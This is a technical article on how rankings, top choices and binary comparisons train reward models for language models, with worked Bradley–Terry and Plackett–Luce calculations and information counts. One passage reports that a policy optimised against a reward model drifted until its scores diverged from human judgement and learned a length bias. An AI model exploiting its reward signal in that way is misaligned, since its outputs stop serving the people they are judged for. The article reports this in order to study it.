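# Rankings and fine-grained labels compared with binary preference comparisons in training language models

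## What a preference label is and how a model learns from it

In preference training, labellers judge a language model's outputs, and an algorithm then makes the better kind of output more likely. An output is one text that the model produces in answer to a prompt, and a labeller is a person or another AI model. Preference training comes after pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually after some practice in imitating good answers written by people. Developers rely on it because nobody can write down a rule for a helpful answer or a clear summary, but people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one. Lambert (2026) observes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they find this far easier than writing a good answer.

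The usual label is a binary comparison, in which the labeller reads two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better. Labellers could also rank several outputs, grade how much better the preferred output is, rate separate qualities, or mark the passage that went wrong. These labels take more time and give labellers more to disagree about, so the practical question is whether an hour of detailed labelling trains a better model than an hour of plain comparisons.

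### From the labeller's screen to a reward model

A labeller sees the prompt "Why is the sky blue? Answer in two sentences." and two outputs. Output A explains stiffly that air scatters blue light more than red. Output B is beautifully written, but its second sentence wrongly claims that the sky reflects the sea. The labeller chooses A, and the dataset now holds the prompt, both outputs and that choice.

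Another labeller might have clicked B. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit, and their labellers agreed with one another on only 72% of comparisons. The researchers themselves did no better on the subset they used to check this, agreeing 73% of the time. A learning method therefore has to treat each label as a noisy sign of quality. The standard way to do so is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a number, its reward r, and assumes that

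P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into the probability that A wins. That probability is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

A reward model supplies these numbers. Developers usually take a language model and swap its last layer, which normally scores candidates for the next word, for one that yields a single number for a prompt and an output together. Training then adjusts the network so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible. For the comparison above this means making the following loss small:

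loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Suppose the reward model starts with the pair in the wrong order, at r(A) = 0.5 and r(B) = 1.5. It assigns the labeller's choice, A, a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If training brings the rewards to r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. At a difference of 4, the loss is 0.02. Each comparison pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, with a strength equal to the probability that the reward model still assigns to the wrong choice. That strength is 0.73 at the start, 0.27 after the swap and 0.02 at a difference of 4, so pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently hardly change it.

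The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 fit the label exactly as well as 1.5 and 0.5, and the added constant may vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions predict the same preferences if their difference depends only on the prompt. So a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself, and the labels can't be used to compare the reward of a poem with that of a proof. Developers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shifted their rewards so that answers written by labellers averaged 0.

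Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the difference between two responses' scores determines how likely a labeller is to prefer one to the other. A single click records only which response the labeller chose, so the reward model has to infer the size of the difference from how often labellers disagree over many similar pairs.

### From rewards to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It writes an output in response to a prompt, the reward model scores the output, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This loop needs no labeller, so Stiennon and colleagues could run it for a million outputs with a reward model trained on about 65,000 human comparisons. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so the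 loop subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts from the starting model. The policy is trained to maximise r(output) − β log(π(output)/π₀(output)), where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the policy gives the output, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.05, the value in their main runs, making an output a thousand times more likely lowers its reward by about 0.35. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is commonly called the "KL penalty".

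Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the policy without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known ideal solution, in which the policy gives each output the probability π = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one and depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the Z terms cancel, since both outputs answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

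loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ).

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B lowers the loss to 0.63. The method is much simpler to run, and it matched or outperformed PPO in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. However, the policy learns only from the outputs in the dataset, whereas a reward model can also score outputs that no labeller saw.

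### What one comparison leaves out

The click on A does not show whether the labeller thought A slightly better or B disgraceful. Nor does it record that the labeller chose A for its accuracy, that B was better written, or that B's first sentence was fine and its second false. It also does not show how a third output, such as one both correct and graceful, would have compared with either. A reward model can recover some of this information by comparing thousands of labels, as it does the size of differences, whereas richer labels collect it directly from the labeller.

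| Format | On the labeller's screen | Stored record | Intended gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary comparison | Two outputs | The better one | The baseline |
| Top choice | Several outputs | The best one | How the winner fares against several rivals, for one reading of the prompt |
| K-way ranking | K outputs | Their complete order, best to worst | How every output fares against every other |
| Strength label | Two outputs and a graded scale | The better one and by how much, or a tie | How much better |
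| Attribute rating | One or more outputs and a list of qualities | A score for each quality | In which respect |
| Span label | An output with selectable passages | Good or bad passages, often with a reason | Because of which passage |
| Step label | A chain of reasoning split into steps | A verdict on each step, such as correct, neutral or incorrect | Where the reasoning fails |

OpenAI used three of these formats in its first few years of preference training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had labellers pick the best of four outputs, so that they read each prompt once for four candidates. Their loss extends the Bradley–Terry loss to four outputs, with the probability of a choice equal to exp(r) for the chosen output divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. They had also tried asking for absolute scores, but found that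 people struggled to give consistent ones. Even when picking the best of four, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers pairs of summaries and asked how confident they were, on a nine-point scale, that one was better. Their loss used only which summary won, but they used the grades to pick out reliable labels for choosing between reward models. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues were asking for rankings of four to nine outputs to collect comparisons faster.

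Discarding the grade is still normal. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces preference data to a chosen and a rejected output before training, and he calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law". The convention is practical because nearly all training software expects pairs, but that doesn't show that the discarded information was worthless.

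### Three tests of a label format

A label format can be judged by the accuracy of the reward model trained on it, by the quality of the resulting policy, and by both of these at equal labelling effort. Accuracy is the easiest to measure. The reward model scores both outputs in each of a set of comparisons held out from its training, and its accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the labeller's preferred output gets the higher reward. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.4% for labellers whose judgements had gone into training and 69.6% for other labellers. Their training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If labellers choose independently and with the same probabilities, that rate of agreement means that even a reward model with every probability exactly right would match somewhere between 73% and 84% of single labels. This leaves little room for improvement, and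 adding data raises accuracy slowly. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, so a new format that gains one per cent helps roughly as much as doubling the dataset did there.

The quality of the policy trained on the labels is a more important test. Judges compare the policy's outputs with those of a fixed baseline and count how often the policy wins. In the same summarisation work, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate such references.

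High reward model accuracy does not guarantee a good policy, mainly because training moves the policy away from the outputs used to measure that accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted more gains while people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Collecting new labels during training can help. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting choices on the policy's newest outputs, and on Reddit summaries labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained only on labels of the original model's outputs. On the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, the new labels made no difference.

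A reward model's average agreement with labellers can also hide a consistent error, which a policy trained on its scores will then learn. On news summaries, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version in 62.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for human judges. The policies learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over imitation alone.

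Accuracy depends on the order of the rewards and ignores their size. If the rewards of all the good outputs move closer together without changing order, accuracy stays the same. But the ideal policy depends on exp(r/β), so it now barely favours the best output over a decent one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore treats accuracy and the spread of rewards over a policy's own outputs as separate properties, and measures both.

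How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality depends on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that scores reward models by accuracy, reports a good correlation with results in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes N outputs and the reward model selects one. The correlation with results after reinforcement learning was low. Policies were markedly worse when the reward model had been trained from a different base model than the policy, or on a different set of prompts, and neither mismatch is visible in an accuracy score. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy, so it exposes the reward model to less unfamiliar text. A gain in accuracy from a new label format is therefore little more than a reason to train a policy and test it.

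The third test, equal labelling effort, is needed because a richer format can look better than it is on both accuracy and policy quality when only the number of examples is held equal. Ten thousand rankings of four outputs imply sixty thousand pairs, but they also require far more reading than ten thousand binary comparisons. A fair trial gives each format the same labelling hours, or the same money, and then measures the reward model and the policy. Binary comparisons are a strong baseline in such a trial because they can make use of extra hours too. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, though they mostly collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

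## How a ranking of several outputs becomes training data

The Bradley–Terry loss for binary comparisons needs a winner and a loser, so the usual way to train on a ranking is to split it into pairs and apply the loss to each, as though the labeller had compared each pair separately. Statisticians call this "rank-breaking". A labeller who ranks A above B above C implies three comparisons: A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. A ranking of K outputs implies K(K−1)/2 comparisons. Because the labeller made the comparisons together, splitting them causes a practical problem in training and, for some kinds of label, a lasting error in the rewards.

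### The InstructGPT procedure

Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to train InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models built on GPT-3. They gathered about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, some from users of OpenAI's developer service and some from labellers. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine outputs. Most of the outputs came from models trained only to imitate human answers, and some came from models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. A ranking of four outputs gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so 33,000 rankings yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

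Shuffling the pairs into one large dataset caused the reward model to overfit within a single pass, learning the particular training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. This happened because each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs across the dataset, so the same text changes the network eight separate times. Reward models of this kind tend to overfit if they are trained on their data more than once, and here a single pass already contained the repeats. When an output reappears, the network can lower the loss by memorizing how that text did in earlier comparisons, without learning what made it good.

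Their remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single element of a training batch. The reward model scores each output once, the training code compares the scores within every pair, and the network changes once for the whole ranking. The loss for one prompt is the average over its pairs:

loss = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose four outputs start with the same reward. The model then gives the winner of each of the six pairs a 50% probability of being preferred, and each pair pushes its winner's reward up and its loser's reward down by 0.5/6, or about 0.08. The top output wins three pairs and gets a push of +0.25. The second wins two and loses one, for a net push of about +0.08. The third gets about −0.08 and the last gets −0.25.

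Grouping the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine outputs also saves computation, because the network processes each output once instead of once per pair. Ouyang and colleagues also report much better accuracy on held-out comparisons. Lambert points out that the averaging stops prompts with more outputs from dominating the loss simply because they generate more pairs. A ranking of nine counts exactly as much as a ranking of four, so the extra work of ordering nine outputs gives a prompt no extra weight in training.

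### A ranking as a series of choices

Grouping the pairs prevents the overfitting, but the loss still multiplies the pair probabilities as if they were independent. The Plackett–Luce model instead gives the probability of the whole ranking. Luce published the underlying theory of choice in 1959 and Plackett independently published his model of rankings in 1975, as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) notes.

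The model describes a labeller who picks the best output, sets it aside, picks the best of what remains, and carries on until one is left. Give each output a weight w = exp(r), the exponential of its reward. At every step, the chance of picking an output is its weight divided by the total weight of the outputs still on the table. For four outputs,

P(A, then B, then C, then D) = w_A/(w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D) × w_B/(w_B + w_C + w_D) × w_C/(w_C + w_D).

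With two outputs, there is only one choice to make, so the formula becomes w_A/(w_A + w_B). This is the Bradley–Terry probability σ(r(A) − r(B)) written in terms of the weights.

Suppose outputs A, B, C and D have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, which correspond to rewards of 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0. The labeller picks A first with probability 4/8, then B with probability 2/4, then C with probability 1/2. The ranking A, B, C, D therefore has probability 0.125.

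Splitting the same ranking gives six pairs:

| Pair | Probability |
|---|---|
| A over B | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| A over C | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| A over D | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| B over C | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| B over D | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| C over D | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Their product is about 0.095. The two figures differ because independent comparisons can contradict one another. If six labellers each judged one of these pairs without seeing the rest, their verdicts would contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, about 49% of the time. A ranking can't contain a circle, so the product formula assigns almost half of its probability to impossible results and is not the true likelihood of a ranking.

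The alternative is to train on the Plackett–Luce probability directly, with loss = −log P(ranking). Lambert cites the Starling models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, as early and popular models trained with such a loss, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO from the same formula. The reward model still takes one output at a time and returns one number.

The two losses push the rewards differently. Starting again from four equal rewards, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes them by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, from the first-ranked output to the last. The overall size of the pushes matters little because developers can adjust the step size, but the pattern is no longer symmetrical. The last output gets the largest push because it was a candidate in all three choices and was never chosen, even in the final choice, where it had an even chance against one other output.

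### When splitting finds the right rewards

The wrong likelihood still leads to the right rewards here, provided that the ranking is complete and the Plackett–Luce model describes the labellers. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) includes an equivalent description of the model that shows why. Each output has a random arrival time from an exponential distribution with mean 1/w, where w is the output's weight, and the outputs are ranked in order of arrival. Outputs with high weights therefore tend to arrive early. Whether A arrives before B does not depend on when C arrives, so the chance that A ranks above B is w_A/(w_A + w_B) however many other outputs are in the ranking.

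In the choice-by-choice formula, with weights 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, A finishes above B if the labeller picks A first (4/7) or picks C first and then A (1/7 × 4/6). These probabilities add up to 2/3, the same as the probability of picking A over B when they are the only two options.

Each pair taken from a complete ranking therefore follows the Bradley–Terry model, and splitting the ranking ignores only the links between pairs. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove that the Bradley–Terry rewards closest to the true distribution of rankings are the true rewards, as long as the comparisons connect all the items being ranked. They also show that fitting on split pairs chooses rewards so that each item's average predicted rank equals its average observed rank. An item's rank is one plus the number of items above it. The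 average of that number depends only on the individual pair probabilities, so the links between pairs do not bias it, though ignoring them reduces precision somewhat.

Their theorems concern a fixed set of items that many people rank. A reward model is usually trained on each set of outputs only once and has to combine what it learns from similar texts. So although the theorems show that splitting complete rankings adds no bias of its own, they don't guarantee that a network trained on a limited number of prompts will learn the right rewards.

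Splitting a label into pairs also preserves the preference ratio between two outputs when labellers pick only their top choice. If a labeller picks A as the best of four, the label becomes the pairs A over B, A over C and A over D. If labellers pick outputs in proportion to weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, they pick A half the time and B a quarter of the time. A therefore beats B in these pairs twice as often as B beats A, which matches the ratio of their weights. Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, base an algorithm on this fact for a seller who must decide which products to offer and sees only which one each customer picks. They prove that the win rates from these split choices converge to the true pair probabilities as choices accumulate.

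Other partial orders allow less freedom in choosing and weighting pairs. Khetan and Oh state the rule, which they credit to Azari Soufiani and colleagues: if the training data compares the output at one position with any output below it, the data must compare it with every output below it and weight all those pairs equally. InstructGPT's loss satisfies the rule because it includes every pair from a complete ranking and weights them equally.

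Khetan and Oh give an example with six items. Item a ranks first, e fifth and f last. Items b, c and d fall between a and e, and all that is known about the order among those three is that b beats c. The ranking implies 13 pairwise comparisons, but only six are safe to use, namely the five in which a beats another item and the one in which e beats f. Including the other seven can leave an error in the rewards that no amount of further data removes.

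The guarantee also assumes that the labelling format fixes in advance which positions the labeller will reveal. It does not cover ties that a labeller records because two outputs look equally good, since how much of the order is recorded then depends on the outputs.

### Keeping only the best and the worst

Developers who want one clear pair per prompt can keep only the best and worst outputs from each ranking. The training data then includes no comparisons between the best output and those ranked in between.

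Suppose labellers rank three outputs, A, B and C, with weights 4, 2 and 1, and the dataset pairs only the first and last outputs in each ranking. The pair "A over C" enters the dataset only when the ranking is A, B, C, which has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. The reverse pair enters only when the ranking is C, B, A, which has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/21. So A beats C eight times as often as C beats A in the dataset, although their true odds are 4 to 1.

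The missing reversals are mostly the narrow ones. Labellers put C above A in 20% of all rankings, but in most of those B ranks first or last, so the pair of extremes includes B. Keeping only the extremes retains 48% of the cases in which A beats C but only 24% of the cases in which C beats A. A Bradley–Terry fit does not correct for this filter, so the scarcity of reversals leads it to score A far above C.

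The other pairs are also harmed, by different amounts. Fitting all the best-and-worst pairs from these rankings gives weights of 8, 2.4 and 1. The table compares this with three other ways of splitting the same labellers' judgements.

| What the dataset keeps | Fitted weights (true weights 4 : 2 : 1) |
|---|---|
| All pairs from the complete ranking | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| The best output against each of the others | 4 : 2 : 1 |
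| The best output against the worst | 8 : 2.4 : 1 |
| Each of the others against the worst | 5.8 : 2.1 : 1 |

All four methods put the outputs in the right order, so an accuracy test would not detect errors in the reward gaps. Keeping only the best and worst widens the gap between A and C by half, from 1.39 to 2.08. The gap between A and B grows by 74% and the gap between B and C by 26%. A stronger KL penalty could cancel the error if every gap grew in the same proportion, but no single setting of β corrects both of these. A policy trained on these rewards will favour the top output over a decent runner-up more strongly than the labellers' preferences justify.

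When only the best and worst of three outputs are known, they determine the whole ranking, and the Plackett–Luce loss can use it. With nine outputs, the seven in the middle could be in any of 5,040 orders, and computing the true likelihood directly requires adding up the probabilities of all of them. It is simpler to use only the choice of best output and compare that output with each of the other eight.

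The last row of the table may be surprising because the Plackett–Luce model doesn't treat naming the worst output as the mirror image of naming the best. The model describes a labeller who works from the top down and puts A last about 10% of the time. A labeller who worked from the bottom up, repeatedly removing the worst output with probabilities proportional to 1/w, would put A last 14% of the time, even though both labellers would choose between any two outputs with the same probabilities. For the second labeller, the worst output, rather than the best, would be the safe one to compare with all the others. A stored ranking doesn't record which way the labeller worked, so choosing a model means guessing.

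### Whether rankings fix an absolute scale

Binary comparisons determine only differences between rewards, and so do rankings under the Plackett–Luce formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) contradicts this formula in the same chapter that presents it, by listing as an advantage of rankings that models trained on whole lists "learn absolute reward scale".

Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor. Adding 2.3 to the four rewards in the earlier example changes the weights to 40, 20, 10 and 10. The ranking A, B, C, D then has probability 40/80 × 20/40 × 10/20, which is again 0.125. The factor cancels in every fraction, so both sets of rewards give every ranking the same probability, and no number of rankings can show which set is correct. For this reason, Khetan and Oh, as well as Han and Xu, must constrain their rewards to sum to zero.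 *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states the same property for language-model training. A reward model trained on rankings is therefore no better at comparing rewards across prompts than one trained on pairs.

"Scale" could also mean the spread of the rewards, which rankings do determine. Doubling all four rewards changes the weights to 16, 4, 1 and 1 and raises the probability of the ranking from 0.125 to 0.24, so we can use the data to test whether the doubled rewards fit better. But binary comparisons also determine the spread, so under this reading the sentence is true but doesn't describe an advantage of rankings over pairs.

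Roitman also says that a ranking captures how much better the first output is than the third. It does give some evidence of this, but only indirectly, because the labeller records an order and no distances. In the example above, the order A, B, C is eight times as likely as C, B, A, whereas a plain comparison favours A over C by only four to one. Ranking B between A and C therefore suggests a wider gap between them.

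Fixing a zero point would require every ranking to include an item with a known value. Saha and Gaillard do this in their shopping problem, where a customer can always buy nothing, by setting the weight of that option to 1. Labellers could likewise have the option to say that no output is acceptable. Rewards would then be comparable across prompts to the extent that labellers hold a poem and a proof to the same standard of acceptability, which is a large assumption.

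### What the other outputs on the screen can change

The Plackett–Luce model depends on Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If labellers choose A twice as often as B when shown only those two, they must still choose A twice as often as B when C and D are also shown. This is why the weights in the formula stay the same as the labeller picks outputs and fewer remain.

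Near-duplicate outputs violate the axiom. Suppose the prompt asks for a short poem about rain, and the policy writes a haiku and a limerick. Half the labellers prefer haiku and half prefer limericks, so the odds between the two poems are even. The policy then writes a second limerick that differs from the first by one word. The labellers who prefer haiku still choose the haiku, but the others split evenly between the limericks, so the haiku is the top choice 50% of the time and each limerick 25%. The odds between the haiku and the original limerick are now 2 to 1. The axiom requires them to stay even, which would give each poem a third of the top choices.

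How much harm this does depends on the label and the loss:

- A reward model trained on the top choices learns that the haiku has twice the weight of either limerick, a reward advantage of 0.69.
- If the labellers give complete rankings and the developer fits the Plackett–Luce model to them, the error reverses. The haiku now comes last in half the rankings, behind both limericks, and its fitted weight is 0.78 times that of a limerick.
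- If the developer splits the complete rankings into pairs, each poem beats each other poem half the time, and all three get the same reward. This matches what labellers would say if they saw any two of the poems.

Splitting the ranking into pairs therefore gives the best answer here, even though it uses the wrong likelihood. It needs only the pair frequencies to follow the Bradley–Terry model, while the Plackett–Luce fit also depends on how the rest of the list affects each choice. This may be one reason splitting sometimes does better in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh got better empirical results from a Bradley–Terry method on split rankings than from a Plackett–Luce fit to the same rankings.

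The comparison doesn't always have that result. When labellers are almost unanimous, both models become very sensitive to small changes in the data. Suppose that A and C each beat B 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts an even contest between A and C. If A's win rate against B rises to 99.9%, which a few careless clicks could cause, the model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time. According to the same paper, Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the Plackett–Luce model is less sensitive to such changes when it works with lists of more than two.

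Near-duplicates are probably a more common problem in preference training than near-unanimity, because labellers agree on only about three comparisons in four. Several samples from one policy can be the same answer in slightly different words, particularly when the prompt is a factual question. In the example of the poems, splitting prevents the distortion in complete rankings but can't correct it in top choices, because in the top-choice data the haiku beats each limerick twice as often as it loses. The best-of-four labels that Ziegler and colleagues collected are open to this distortion whichever loss a developer uses. A simple precaution is to remove near-copies before labellers see the list, which also saves them from reading the same answer twice.

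## How much more a ranking tells than a single comparison

A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, but the pairs overlap in the information they give a reward model. A labeller who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. To judge rankings at equal labelling effort, a developer needs to know a ranking's pair equivalent, which is the number of independent binary comparisons that would carry as much information. It is about 3.8 for a ranking of four outputs and 12.3 for nine.

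These pair equivalents were calculated for this report from the Plackett–Luce formula, not taken from published work. They apply to the simplest case, in which all K outputs have the same true reward, so every order is equally likely.

### Counting a ranking in pairs

The calculation starts with how each label pushes the rewards during training. When a reward model scores two outputs equally, one comparison pushes the winner's reward up by 0.5 and the loser's down by 0.5. If the outputs are equally good, each wins half the time and the pushes cancel over many labels. The pushes don't fully cancel if the scores are slightly wrong, and the remainder moves the scores towards their correct values.

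Fisher information measures how much one label reveals about the rewards. It is the average squared gradient of the label's log-probability, computed at the correct rewards. When the loss is based on the true probability of the label, Fisher information also determines how fast the loss rises above its minimum as the scores move away from the correct rewards. After many labels, the variance of the error in the estimated rewards is inversely proportional to the number of labels times the information in each, so doubling the information per label reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of labels.

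For a binary comparison of two equal outputs, the squared pushes add up to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. For a ranking of four equal outputs, the squares of the Plackett–Luce pushes given earlier (+0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08) add up to 1.917, which is 3.83 times as much. So one ranking of four gives as much information as 3.83 comparisons spread evenly over the six possible pairs.

The general formula comes from taking the ranking one choice at a time. When a labeller picks the best of m equal outputs, the loss pushes the chosen one up by 1 − 1/m and each of the others down by 1/m. The squares add up to

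(1 − 1/m)² + (m − 1) × (1/m)² = 1 − 1/m.

A ranking of K outputs consists of a choice among K, then a choice among K − 1, and so on down to two. The squares from these choices simply add. All the outputs still on the table got the same push from each earlier choice, and the pushes from a later choice sum to zero, so the cross terms vanish. The total is

(1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K−1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

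Dividing K − H by 0.5, the value for a single comparison, gives a ranking of K items a pair equivalent of 2(K − H). This is 3.83 at K = 4, where H is 2.083, and 12.34 at K = 9, where H is 2.829.

A top choice contains only the first of these choices, so it is worth 2(1 − 1/K) pairs. That is 1.5 for the best of four and 1.78 for the best of nine, and it stays below 2 for a list of any length. When the best of a hundred outputs is picked, each of the other 99 was almost certain to lose anyway, so its loss is weak evidence about its quality. The same formula gives the value of adding a Kth output to a ranking, so the ninth output adds eight implied pairs but only 1.78 pair equivalents.

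By this count, the 33,000 rankings used to train InstructGPT carry about as much information as 130,000 to 410,000 independent comparisons, although they imply 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

The result does not require exact ties. With the unequal weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 from the earlier example, the squared pushes average 1.68 for a ranking and 0.41 for a randomly chosen pair, a ratio of 4.1. The ratio is only a rough guide here because some rewards gain more precision than others.

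### What splitting loses

Treating the pairs from one ranking as independent loses some precision. For four outputs, the six pair losses together push the rewards by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the squares of these pushes add up to 5. For six independent comparisons, the squares would add up to 6 × 0.5 = 3 on average. Each pair taken alone still follows the Bradley–Terry model, so a wrong reward changes the average push by the same amount in both cases. But the variance of the pushes is 5/3 as large when the pairs all come from one ranking. The six pairs therefore carry as much information as 6 × 3/5 = 3.6 independent ones, or 94% of the information in the full ranking.

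When a ranking of nine outputs is split into 36 pairs, the pushes run from +4 to −4 and their squares add up to 60, compared with 18 for 36 independent comparisons. The pairs are therefore worth 36 × 18/60 = 10.8 independent comparisons, or 88% of the full ranking's 12.3. For K outputs, the pairs are worth 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)) independent comparisons, and their share of the full ranking's value falls towards 75% as the list gets longer. Splitting a top choice into pairs loses nothing when rewards are equal, because the pairs produce pushes in the same proportions as the undivided choice.

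| Label | Pairs it implies | Pair equivalent | Pair equivalent after splitting | Pair equivalent per output read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ranking of 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of 6 | 15 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 1.18 |
| Ranking of 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.37 |
| Best of 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Best of 9 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.20 |

Losing 6% or 12% of the information is acceptable in exchange for a loss function that every training library supports, and near-duplicate outputs are also less likely to distort the result when rankings are split into pairs. The way rankings are weighted can waste more information. InstructGPT's averaged loss gives a ranking of nine outputs the same weight as a ranking of four, although the ranking of nine carries about three times as much information. If half the rankings have four outputs and half have nine, and the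 reward model learns features that apply across prompts, averaging wastes about a quarter of the information that the split pairs could supply. Adding up the pair losses without averaging wastes about 6%, and dividing each ranking's total by K + 1 wastes none.

The last column of the table shows that choosing the best of four outputs gives less information per output read than a binary comparison. A top choice can still give more information for the time spent if the prompt is long, because the labeller reads the prompt only once. If reading takes all the time and choosing takes none, a top choice among K outputs beats a binary comparison only when the prompt is longer than K − 2 outputs, which is two outputs for the best of four. Prompts that long are common in summarisation, where Ziegler and colleagues used the format, and rare when a one-line question gets a long answer. Under the same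 assumption, rankings beat binary comparisons at any prompt length, though putting nine outputs in order takes time beyond reading them.

### What the theorems add

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares using the full Plackett–Luce likelihood with using the pairs split from each ranking. Its theorems assume that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and output, but not that the outputs are equally good. In a language model, the features would be the numbers that reach the last layer, and training would change only that layer's weights. Developers normally train the whole network, so the theorems cover a simplified version of the task.

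Within this setting, they prove that both methods converge on the true rewards, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rankings. They also prove that the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient, so with enough rankings its estimates vary less. However, the theorem's printed formula for the full likelihood's information counts each pair of outputs twice, which overstates its advantage. At K = 2, for example, the two methods are identical, but the formula makes the full likelihood twice as efficient.

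For a limited number of rankings, the proven error bounds favor splitting rankings into pairs. The bound for the full likelihood grows with the square of K, while the bound for split pairs does not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis, and their simulation supports them. They gave each output three random features, drew random weights for those features, and fitted both methods to between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine outputs. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine outputs than with four. The calculated losses of 12% and 6% predict the same pattern.

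On how the value of a label grows with the length of the list, the closest results come from a search problem. A learner has n items and repeatedly shows a labeller a set of k of them, choosing each set in the light of earlier answers. The aim is to find an item that is nearly the best, which here means that it would beat the best item with a probability above 0.5 − ε. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove that if the labeller names only the winner of each set, the number of queries needed is of the order of

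(n/ε²) × ln(1/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The set size k does not appear. Showing ten items at a time instead of two gives no faster rate, because a larger set tests more items at once but also gives each of them less chance of winning. This fits the ceiling of two pairs on the value of a top choice, since a fixed factor of two makes no difference to the order of growth.

If the labeller instead puts the top m items of each set in order, the number of queries falls by a factor of m, up to logarithmic terms. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) proves the same two results for the harder task of ordering all n items, where the logarithm becomes ln(n/δ). Similarly, naming the best three of nine outputs in order is worth 5.2 pairs, 2.9 times as much as naming only the best. So the information in a label grows with the number of choices the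 labeller makes, but much more slowly than the number of pairs those choices imply.

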